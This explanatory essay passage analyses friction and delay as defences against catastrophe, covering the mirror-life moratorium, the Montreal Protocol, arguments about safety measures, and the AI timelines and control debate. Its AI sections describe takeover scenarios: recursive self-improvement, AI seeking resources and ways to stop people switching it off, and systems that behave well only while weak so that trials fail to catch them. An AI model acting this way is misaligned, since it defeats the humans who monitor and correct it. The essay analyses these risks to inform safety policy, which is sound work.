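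The warning has critics. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that some researchers think it unwise to call for a moratorium so long before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a debate in Geneva where participants discussed the funding behind the recent warnings, much of which comes from philanthropies concerned with human extinction. The funding is a fair reason to seek other opinions, but it doesn't affect whether an immune system would recognise a mirror bacterium. Scientists who abandon their own projects also give something up, which makes their warning more credible. A harder problem is that nobody can fully test whether a mirror bacterium would be dangerous without making one.

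For now the restraint seems to be working. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists who issued the warning do not believe anyone is actively trying to make mirror bacteria. Mint attributes the restraint to five conditions: the field agreed that the harm would be impossible to contain, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous work, the community was small, no state was racing to be first, and the pioneers were willing to stop.

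At least two of these conditions could change without anyone deciding to break the moratorium. Laboratories still make mirror enzymes and proteins because they may be useful in medicine, and each improvement in making them also brings a mirror cell a little closer. Researchers at the University of Minnesota announced in 2026 that they had assembled a synthetic cell from non-living chemicals, and that it could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. A mirror cell would need similar techniques, although this cell was not a mirror cell and was not fully alive. As these techniques become cheaper, more people will be able to use them.

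Suppose that each laboratory able to make a mirror bacterium has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in any year, whether from malice or because it honestly believes the danger exaggerated. With ten such laboratories, the chance that at least one does it in a given year is

$$1 - 0.999^{10} \approx 0.01.$$

With a thousand, it is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

A moratorium that could have lasted for decades will now probably fail within a year or two, even though no laboratory has become less responsible. Sandberg calls a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many well-meaning people can act alone, the one who most underestimates the harm may decide for all of them.

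Restraint of this kind therefore only delays the danger unless people strengthen it before the techniques spread. The Carnegie Endowment recommends that scientists and funders first make voluntary commitments that prepare the way for government action. The government could then control key techniques or materials as well as the final step. Scientists do not yet agree on how early in the process restrictions should begin, because the techniques that lead to mirror cells also produce useful mirror molecules.

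In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) want the United States to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is trying. They recommend working openly with China in particular, since an agreement among allies alone could start the race it was meant to prevent. They also urge governments to start work on treaties and laws now, because these take a long time.

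### The Montreal Protocol

At the Geneva debate, two speakers cited the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. This treaty phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from most of the sun's ultraviolet light.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. In March 1985 governments signed a convention that committed them to little more than research and cooperation. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning dramatically each spring. The convention had already given negotiators a forum and a framework, and in September 1987 they agreed in Montreal that industrial countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They tightened the treaty as the evidence grew worse. In 1990 they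 agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996.

The hole still opens every spring, but scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in about forty years. A simulation that NASA scientists published in 2009 suggests that without the treaty, and with CFC production growing by 3 per cent a year, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

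The first agreement was too weak, but the preparation gave governments a way to meet regularly, review the science and change their commitments. The treaty has also survived cheating. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

However, governments took thirteen years to get from the first warning to the treaty, and they had that much time because CFCs do their damage gradually. CFCs also trap heat. Bostrom imagines a world where industry had found far more uses for them and their effect on the climate was dramatic but delayed. The same institutions, working just as fast, might then have acted too late.

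With mirror life, governments could not start with a weak agreement and strengthen it after seeing some damage. Kalra and colleagues think there may be few reliable warning signs, and that containment could become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. The negotiators in Montreal also expected substitutes for CFCs, had only a few large producers to deal with, and knew that one factory breaking the rules would not cause a catastrophe.

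### When safety makes the fall worse

Friction slows remedies as well as weapons. In the 1960s the United States began to fit nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that block a weapon's use without a code. Sandberg writes that military resentment delayed the locks' proper use for many years, and that officers may have set some codes to all zeros. The weapons remained ready for use during the delay. At the Geneva debate, Adam Day of the United Nations University blamed the slow response to climate change on "policy lag" rather than a lack of foresight, since people had known of its dangers for thirty years.

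Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that a safety measure can do harm even when it works as intended. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall. If she gets it, she will die instead of breaking a few bones, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

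They think that work on AI safety may have the same structure. Their argument has four premises, here in the version that concerns AI:

- *Certain failure*: a safety failure will occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- *Getting worse*: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
- *Comparison*: safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the time of that first failure.
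- *Common decency*: if we expect an action to make things worse, we should not do it.

It follows that we should not provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues see this more as a puzzle than as a policy, and challenge anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false. They do not apply the argument to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not grow more dangerous over time.

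The argument counts against measures like chalk, but not against everything that delays a disaster. Suppose the climber climbs 2 metres a minute and falls after 10 minutes on average, from an average height of 20 metres. If chalk halves her chance of slipping in any minute, she lasts 20 minutes on average and falls from 40 metres. If heavy boots halve her speed but leave her chance of slipping in any minute unchanged, she still lasts 10 minutes on average but falls from only 10 metres. An obstacle that slows the growth of a dangerous technology is more like the boots. But if her chance of slipping were fixed for each metre rather than each minute, the boots would only delay a fall from the same average height.

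Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. The optimistic one is that failure is not certain and that safety can be expected to improve faster than danger grows. They answer that safety depends on fallible people and devices, which can realistically be made only so reliable. Near-perfect safety also needs very precise control, they argue, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, chance would sometimes favour danger, and the later this first happened, the worse it would be.

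These are good reasons to expect the hazard rate to stay above zero. If it stays above some fixed level for ever, failure is certain. But this assumes that the climb never ends. A climber could stop on a ledge, and people could likewise decide not to build more powerful systems. Cappelen and colleagues mention that possibility only briefly, as a subject for further work, although it would defeat their first premise.

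It also matters how much worse a later failure would be. Suppose that a safety measure has a chance $q$ of preventing failure altogether, and otherwise makes the failure $k$ times as harmful. It reduces the expected harm if

$$q > 1 - \frac{1}{k}.$$

The measure needs a better than even chance of preventing the later failure if that failure would be twice as bad as the early one, and a more than 99 per cent chance if it would be a hundred times as bad. But if an early failure would already kill everyone, a later one would be about as bad, so $k$ is about 1 and almost any chance of prevention is worth having. Cappelen and colleagues accept in a note that if there is a maximum level of damage, their argument applies only until a failure might cause that much.

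A second kind of reply accepts that failure will come but tries to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Those who object to this reply answer that great damage is much harder to undo than to cause, and that mitigation which postpones a failure may still make that failure worse. They concede that some measures are good at both postponing failure and limiting the damage. Handles fixed to the rock would let the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so she might be hurt less despite falling from higher up.

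The third reply, which they call holism, is to consider all the consequences instead of only the first failure. In their example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger, because the town is now first, but it still saves 2,000 people. They say holists challenge the comparison premise. But the example seems to accept that premise, since the first disaster is larger. It seems to refute the getting-worse premise instead.

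A holist can also argue that a serious failure would teach people more than a mild one. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. This reply assumes that the first fall does not change how people climb afterwards. But a small accident might frighten people into stopping, which would support Cappelen and colleagues, or it might be too mild for anyone to notice.

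### What is a delay worth?

Suppose that no exit exists, that the catastrophe is certain, and that waiting will not make it worse. Delay still gives people more life. If eight billion people were going to die this year and an obstacle postpones their deaths by thirty years, they and their descendants gain roughly

$$8 \text{ billion} \times 30 = 240 \text{ billion}$$

years of life, if the population stays about the same. Bostrom observes that even people who thought devastation unavoidable might prefer it to happen after they and their loved ones were dead. The people alive when it did happen might wish that it had come before they were born, but in that case they would almost certainly never have existed.

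Delay also does harm if the dangerous technology would have done some good first. Suppose an advance in biology would save a million patients a year before it led to disaster. If both come ten years later, the patients who fall ill during those ten years die without it, even though it eventually saves no fewer people in total. Bostrom calls the idea that waiting is harmful the bleeding world hypothesis. If people are dying or suffering in large numbers from things better technology could prevent, somebody who cares mainly about them has a reason to accept more risk for the sake of speed.

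The other benefit of delay is the chance to learn something and act on it. This would be worthless to someone who knew that no remedy was possible, but hardly anyone can know that. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a remedy is possible, and that if it is, twenty more years of research would have a 50 per cent chance of finding it in time. The delay then lowers the eventual probability of catastrophe from 100 to 95 per cent. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the delay saves an expected 400 million lives.

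Much shorter delays can also matter. Bostrom makes this point in reply to scientists who say that if they do not develop a dangerous technology, somebody else will. He argues that they are wasting their time unless their work changes when the technology arrives, and that if it does, even a month could be important. Suppose a new weapon carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in each month before a defence is ready, and the defence will be ready on a fixed date. A scientist whose refusal delays the weapon by one month then removes almost one percentage point of risk, even though somebody else eventually builds it.

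## Advanced AI: the case the analogy was made for

Armstrong brought up the bomber to criticise a forecast about artificial intelligence. He called the forecast the Omohundro-Yudkowsky model, after Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of very capable AI.

The model begins with recursive self-improvement. Designing AI systems is a task that a capable enough AI could do. If it designs a better successor, the successor can design a better one still, perhaps in less time. Suppose that the first round takes two years and that each later round takes half as long as the one before. All the rounds together, however many there are, take no more than

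$$2 + 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \cdots = 4$$

years. In the first three and a half years people would see only three new systems, and in the next six months they would see any number.

The model also includes a claim about what such a system would do. Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would have reason to want some of the same things, such as money, more computers and a way to stop people switching them off. The usual example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It takes over the world's resources, including those people need to survive, so that it can make more paperclips.

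Friction slows this series. Suppose every round also needs three months of real-world tests, which no amount of intelligence can shorten. Ten rounds then take about six and a half years, and each further round adds at least three months. People would have some time to react to each new system.

Even after allowing for friction, Armstrong thought a fast and deadly outcome was likely enough to justify every effort to prevent it, and he did not think a slow one would be much better. The safeguards he proposed attempting included surrounding the AI with "uploads", software copies of human minds that could think as fast as it did, and building only AI that answered questions or was designed to affect the world as little as possible. People could also leave some of the work to those alive at the time, who would understand the systems much better.

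He thought these safeguards had practically no chance against a very fast takeover. Suppose one of them has a 30 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe in a slow scenario and none in a fast one. Somebody who gives the slow scenario a probability of 10 per cent should expect the safeguard to work 3 per cent of the time. If they give it 60 per cent, the figure rises to 18 per cent, and building the safeguard looks much more worthwhile. In this example, friction lowers the eventual probability of catastrophe, but only if somebody builds the safeguard.

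### Is AI a normal technology?

The current version of the dispute began with *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, and getting people and organisations to use the product. Methods can improve very quickly while the later stages take decades. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because their owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work.

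Products also improve slowly when mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data, but it took them over twenty years because they could not put unsafe cars on public roads. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra summarised his view as being that progress is delayed because developers must wait for real-world data and because people may not want to be test subjects while developers fix a system's faults.

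By itself, this argument shows only that the effects of AI will come late, but Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can stay in control. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but argue that capable systems need not gain enough power to cause a catastrophe, because organisations decide how much power to give them. A company can limit a system to the data and tools it needs for its task, monitor its behaviour, and install automatic cut-outs like those that stop trading when a market crashes. Outside the company, better computer security and checks on the materials for biological weapons would protect people from misuse, and to some extent from an AI that acted against its owner's intentions.

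The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published its scenario *AI 2027* the same month. It describes a world in which AI research is automated and superhuman AI soon follows. The group's main objection, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, is that adoption will not be slow, because the most aggressive users will set the pace. A hospital may take years to approve an official AI tool, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions.

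Most of the economy could also adopt AI slowly without slowing the part of the scenario that matters most. AI Futures Project says its forecast depends on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use its newest system for research without customers' permission. Narayanan and Kapoor expect harm to come mainly from deployment rather than development, and they explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. Evidence about how slowly ordinary firms change therefore bears on only part of the disagreement.

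As a fallback, the group argues that difficulty changes only the date of a catastrophe. It writes that even if AI develops as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, "it will be a problem for our children, rather than ourselves". But the group agrees that controls on early systems are valuable because they give people time to find better methods, and in one version of its scenario, an imperfect control system helps humanity survive.

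### Which premises the two sides accept

Both sides largely accept the report's first premise, that builders persist. They expect companies to keep making AI more capable, though they disagree about how soon and by what route.

Narayanan and Kapoor also accept something close to the second premise, that when one route is blocked, another replaces it. They argue against non-proliferation, attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training a given system keeps falling. If a government stopped one developer, another could take its place. The AI Futures Project is more hopeful because it expects the largest companies to reach dangerous capabilities long before anyone else, so rules for those companies and treaties between countries could achieve a lot.

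They disagree more sharply about the third premise, that nothing ends the danger first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to adapt as AI spreads. AI Futures Project thinks their methods would fail against much more capable systems, and compares the problem to espionage. Good passwords protect a person from ordinary criminals, but an intelligence agency must also make sure that its own employees are not enemy spies. Likewise, people who used AI to defend against AI would need to make sure that the defending systems were not working against them.

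Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an organisation will give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before it controlled a factory. This argument is persuasive for faults that show up early, but much less so for a system that behaves well only while it has little power. They regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and correct.

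How much a slow rollout helps depends on whether they are right about detection. Suppose that one system in ten is dangerous, and that trials never reject a safe one. If trials catch 90 per cent of the dangerous systems, the share of dangerous ones among those that pass is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.90 + 0.01} \approx 0.011,$$

or about 1 per cent. If trials catch only 10 per cent of them, the share is

$$\frac{0.09}{0.90 + 0.09} \approx 0.091,$$

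which is barely lower than before anyone ran a trial. Repeating the same trials for another ten years would not help if they could not reveal the fault.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, accepts much of the case for slow adoption but argues that a slow transformation can still differ in kind from earlier ones. Its example is chess. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one human and one computer, and argued for years that they were stronger than a computer alone. According to the critique, the human partner no longer added anything by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that AI alone will not be more capable than people using AI. They treat chess as an exception because it rewards fast calculation in a way that most human work does not.

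The chess example shows that human supervision can be useful for years and then stop being useful. It can't show whether the same will happen in medicine or government, where people also decide what the work is for. If it did, institutions that had adapted to supervising AI would be relying on supervision that was no longer useful.

### The possible exception

Members of both teams spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for something about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed, and found nothing. That November, they described what they agreed on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both teams thought AI would behave like a normal technology until it reached "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They also thought that if companies built and deployed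 such systems within ten years, the results would not be normal at all.

*AI 2027* predicted that progress would accelerate dramatically once AI could do AI research without human help, but Narayanan and Kapoor expected a lack of real-world data to hold it back. They thought that strong AGI would have to develop through long experience outside the laboratory, and that their framework might still be useful if AGI came gradually.

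Narayanan and Kapoor argue that repeated contact with the real world both delays AI and gives people the chance to discover its faults. Other kinds of friction can cause delay without teaching people much. A shortage of computer chips, for example, could postpone strong AGI by ten years, but people would not learn much about a system's faults before it existed.

Narayanan told O'Reilly that he and Kapoor did not expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception to the usual patterns of slow adoption. But in a statement quoted by Asterisk, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful unless and until there is a discontinuity, and said he was not very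 worried about self-improvement.

### The evidence to late 2026

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the predictions that its scenario had made for 2025. It found that the measurable ones were coming true at about two-thirds of the predicted pace. The scenario, published in April 2025, had strong AGI arriving about two and a half years later. If everything took half as long again, it would arrive after

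$$2.5 \times 1.5 = 3.75$$

years, around the start of 2029. This is a small delay for a forecast that many people had thought absurd. But one year's results say little about later years, especially since the scenario predicts that progress will speed up when AI takes over the research.

The group had already pushed back its forecasts. When Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen published *AI 2027*, their median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031 respectively. By November 2025, according to Asterisk, those dates had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033 because of events since publication and improvements to their model. They still thought methods of control would fail as AI became increasingly superhuman. So they treated the new evidence as a reason to expect the danger later, and did not say it had made them less worried about the danger itself.

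Test scores cannot easily settle the dispute, because both teams agreed that AI might match or beat human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks leave out most of what makes professional work difficult, while the AI Futures team treats some tests of research skill as important evidence that automated research is near.

AI adoption looks fast or slow depending on the measure. One survey found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in August 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this use came to only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official might settle a major policy in one short session. Both points seem right, and neither number measures how good the decisions made with AI were.

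Many people also don't use the best systems available to them. Narayanan told O'Reilly that, according to OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users and 7 per cent of its paying users had been using certain more advanced models on a given day. This was in 2025, when people still had to choose those models from a menu. Changing the default can remove this sort of obstacle overnight, but retraining a profession takes much longer.

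Later evidence on profits supports the same conclusion. In a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, 37 per cent reported that AI had contributed at all to operating profit, according to Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) argued in November that people were adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable. Derek Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet's claim that AI still could not do the whole of any job that existed in 2022 without supervision.

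On the other side, *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote about 90 per cent of its own code, and that an OpenAI model disproved an important conjecture in geometry. It also says that two of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are false or likely to be false soon. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If those predictions fail, human supervisors may have less of an advantage over AI than Narayanan and Kapoor assumed.

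Both teams expected modest profits alongside rapidly improving systems in the years before strong AGI, so this evidence contradicts neither account. It does count against the views that a better test score would change the economy within months and that slow adoption meant AI research had stalled.

### Do people who expect AI later also expect less danger?

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of an exchange between people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger. The two groups read each other's arguments and discussed them for weeks, but hardly changed their minds. At the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent among the worried and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics.

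These are probabilities by a date, so they combine a view about timing with a view about danger. Suppose two people agree that strong AGI will certainly arrive one day and will then have a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. One thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it will arrive by 2100, and the other thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. Their answers for 2100 are

$$0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06.$$

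One seems more than four times as worried, although both put the eventual probability at 30 per cent.

Timing alone can hardly explain the gap in the 2024 exchange, however. The worriers' figure was about 167 times the sceptics'. If the worriers thought that dangerous AI was certain to arrive by 2100, and both groups agreed on the danger once it arrived, the sceptics would have had to give its arrival this century a chance of only

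$$\frac{0.0012}{0.2} = 0.006,$$

or 0.6 per cent. That is possible but extreme. More probably, the groups also disagreed about what would happen if such systems were built this century.

People who expect AI to arrive later may also expect it to be less dangerous, for several reasons. They may expect safety research to make progress in the meantime, or think that whatever slows AI also makes it easier to understand. Others distrust the whole argument, so they expect AI to arrive later and also to be less dangerous. Only the first two reasons suggest that delaying AI would reduce the risk, so a survey that found a correlation between later dates and lower risk would not show that a pause would help.

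### Choosing when to arrive

Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares the danger from AI with the other dangers people face before advanced AI is built. He assumes that a superintelligent AI under human control could reduce most other risks. Delay gives people more time to make AI safe, but it also prolongs their exposure to other dangers, such as engineered viruses. He concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with the others, and to increase it if the others are higher.

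A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Let $p(T)$ be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe if it arrives after $T$ years, and let $b$ be the yearly hazard rate from everything else. If a safe arrival ends the other dangers, the total risk is

$$1 - e^{-bT}\bigl(1 - p(T)\bigr).$$

Suppose that $b$ is 0.1 per cent and that AI would carry a 20 per cent risk if it arrived now. In the middle column, safety research halves the risk from AI every twenty years, and in the last column it has no effect.

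| AI arrives after | Total risk if research works | Total risk if research fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 20% | 20% |
| 20 years | 12% | 22% |
| 50 years | 8% | 24% |
| 100 years | 10% | 28% |
| 200 years | 18% | 35% |

If research works, total risk is lowest with a delay of about 57 years. By then the danger from AI is so small that another year of research removes less risk than another year of waiting adds. If research fails, every year of delay raises the total risk. Delay also raises it from the first year if the risk from AI is only 2 per cent now, even if research halves that risk every twenty years.

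McAleese discusses factors that could raise or lower the risk on arrival. A war might make AI more dangerous by encouraging governments to rush, whereas improvements in human intelligence might help people make it safe. If companies accumulate computer chips during a delay, the next system may be a much bigger jump. Nobody can measure how quickly the risk on arrival would fall, so the table is useful for seeing what an argument for delay assumes, but not for choosing a date.

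In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers the problem from the position of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, because everyone now alive will die of something and superintelligence might cure the diseases of old age. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a healthy person who plays it can only lose.

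His simplest model gives people about 40 more years of life without superintelligence. If it arrives safely, they stay about as unlikely to die each year as a healthy 20-year-old, and can expect about 1,400 years. With a probability $p$ that it kills everyone, they can expect more years by going ahead if

$$1400\,(1 - p) > 40, \quad\text{so}\quad p < 0.97.$$

This calculation compares going ahead now with never doing so, so it does not show that people should accept a 97 per cent risk if waiting a few years would greatly reduce it. Bostrom therefore adds models in which safety improves over time, and in which people give more weight to years that are sooner or happier. In many of these models, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before putting it fully to use. Researchers could learn a lot about safety during that pause because they would have the actual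 system to study. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

The best length of wait depends heavily on whose lives count. The 57-year wait in the table's research-works column is based on a 0.1 per cent risk of another catastrophe. An ordinary person's chance of dying each year is higher, averaging about 0.75 per cent worldwide. With that figure in place of the 0.1 per cent, someone who wanted only the best chance of living to see a safe arrival would wait about three years. Waiting 57 years would cut that chance from 80 to about 63 per cent, and by more in reality, since death rates rise as people age.

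Bostrom deliberately leaves out people who have not been born. Anyone who cares about them will accept more delay, because a catastrophe would prevent all their lives while a delay would not. His results also depend on superintelligence being able to extend life greatly, and soon enough to help people who are already old, so anyone who doubts this has much less reason to hurry.

### What has to happen in the time gained

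Proposals in 2026 to slow the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, depend on the same comparison. A slowdown lowers the eventual risk only if people use the time to make AI safer, and do so faster than new dangers build up.

Suppose strong AGI would take ten years at the present speed, and a slowdown stretches this to twenty. If safety research continues at its old speed and halves the risk every twenty years, the risk on arrival falls from 14 to 10 per cent. But if safety researchers can learn only by studying each new generation of systems, the slowdown also halves the speed at which they learn, and the risk stays at 14 per cent. The result would probably lie between the two, because researchers can spend years improving tests on existing systems but can't directly study faults that appear only in a system nobody has built.

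Short pauses therefore achieve little unless researchers have something specific to do during them. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It asked companies and outside experts to use the time to agree on shared safety rules. No such pause took place. If research lowered the risk at the rate in the table, six months of it would have cut the risk from 20 to about 19.7 per cent. That change is small, but across eight billion people it amounts to about 27 million expected deaths avoided.

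How long one company can usefully pause also depends on its lead over its rivals. If it is a year ahead, it can spend up to a year on safety and still be the first to build a dangerous system. If it waits two years, a less careful company may build one first, in which case the delay has changed who builds the system but hasn't removed the danger. The second premise applies here too. Companies can avoid this problem by slowing down together, but then each has to check that the others are really doing so.

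The two sides of the "normal technology" dispute would also prepare differently. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful AI to be widely available so that defenders can use it and no company becomes a single point of failure. They acknowledge that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A government that followed their advice during a slowdown would be safer if they are right about AI. If they are wrong, it might be in more danger when the slowdown ended.

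They and the AI Futures authors do agree on several measures that would help in either case. According to Asterisk, these include independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and technical expertise inside governments. Both teams also want governments to watch for rapid AI progress that a company keeps secret. A slowdown could give governments time to set up these measures, but governments could start without one.

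People may not use the time they have to prepare. AI Futures Project gives the example of bacteria that resist almost all antibiotics, a problem doctors could have reduced by prescribing fewer antibiotics decades ago. Narayanan and Kapoor think that preparing too early is also a problem. Somebody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for factories, but would have wasted time trying to predict computers. This is a good reason to postpone detailed plans for an AI that nobody can yet describe, but a weaker reason to postpone training inspectors or negotiating treaties, which take years and would be useful for many kinds of AI.

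A halt can instead last until developers meet a condition. In October 2025 a public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and until the public strongly supported it. Such a ban would not expire on a set date regardless of whether anyone was ready. But if scientists never agreed, governments would have to enforce it indefinitely, while cheaper computing made the banned work possible for more and more developers.
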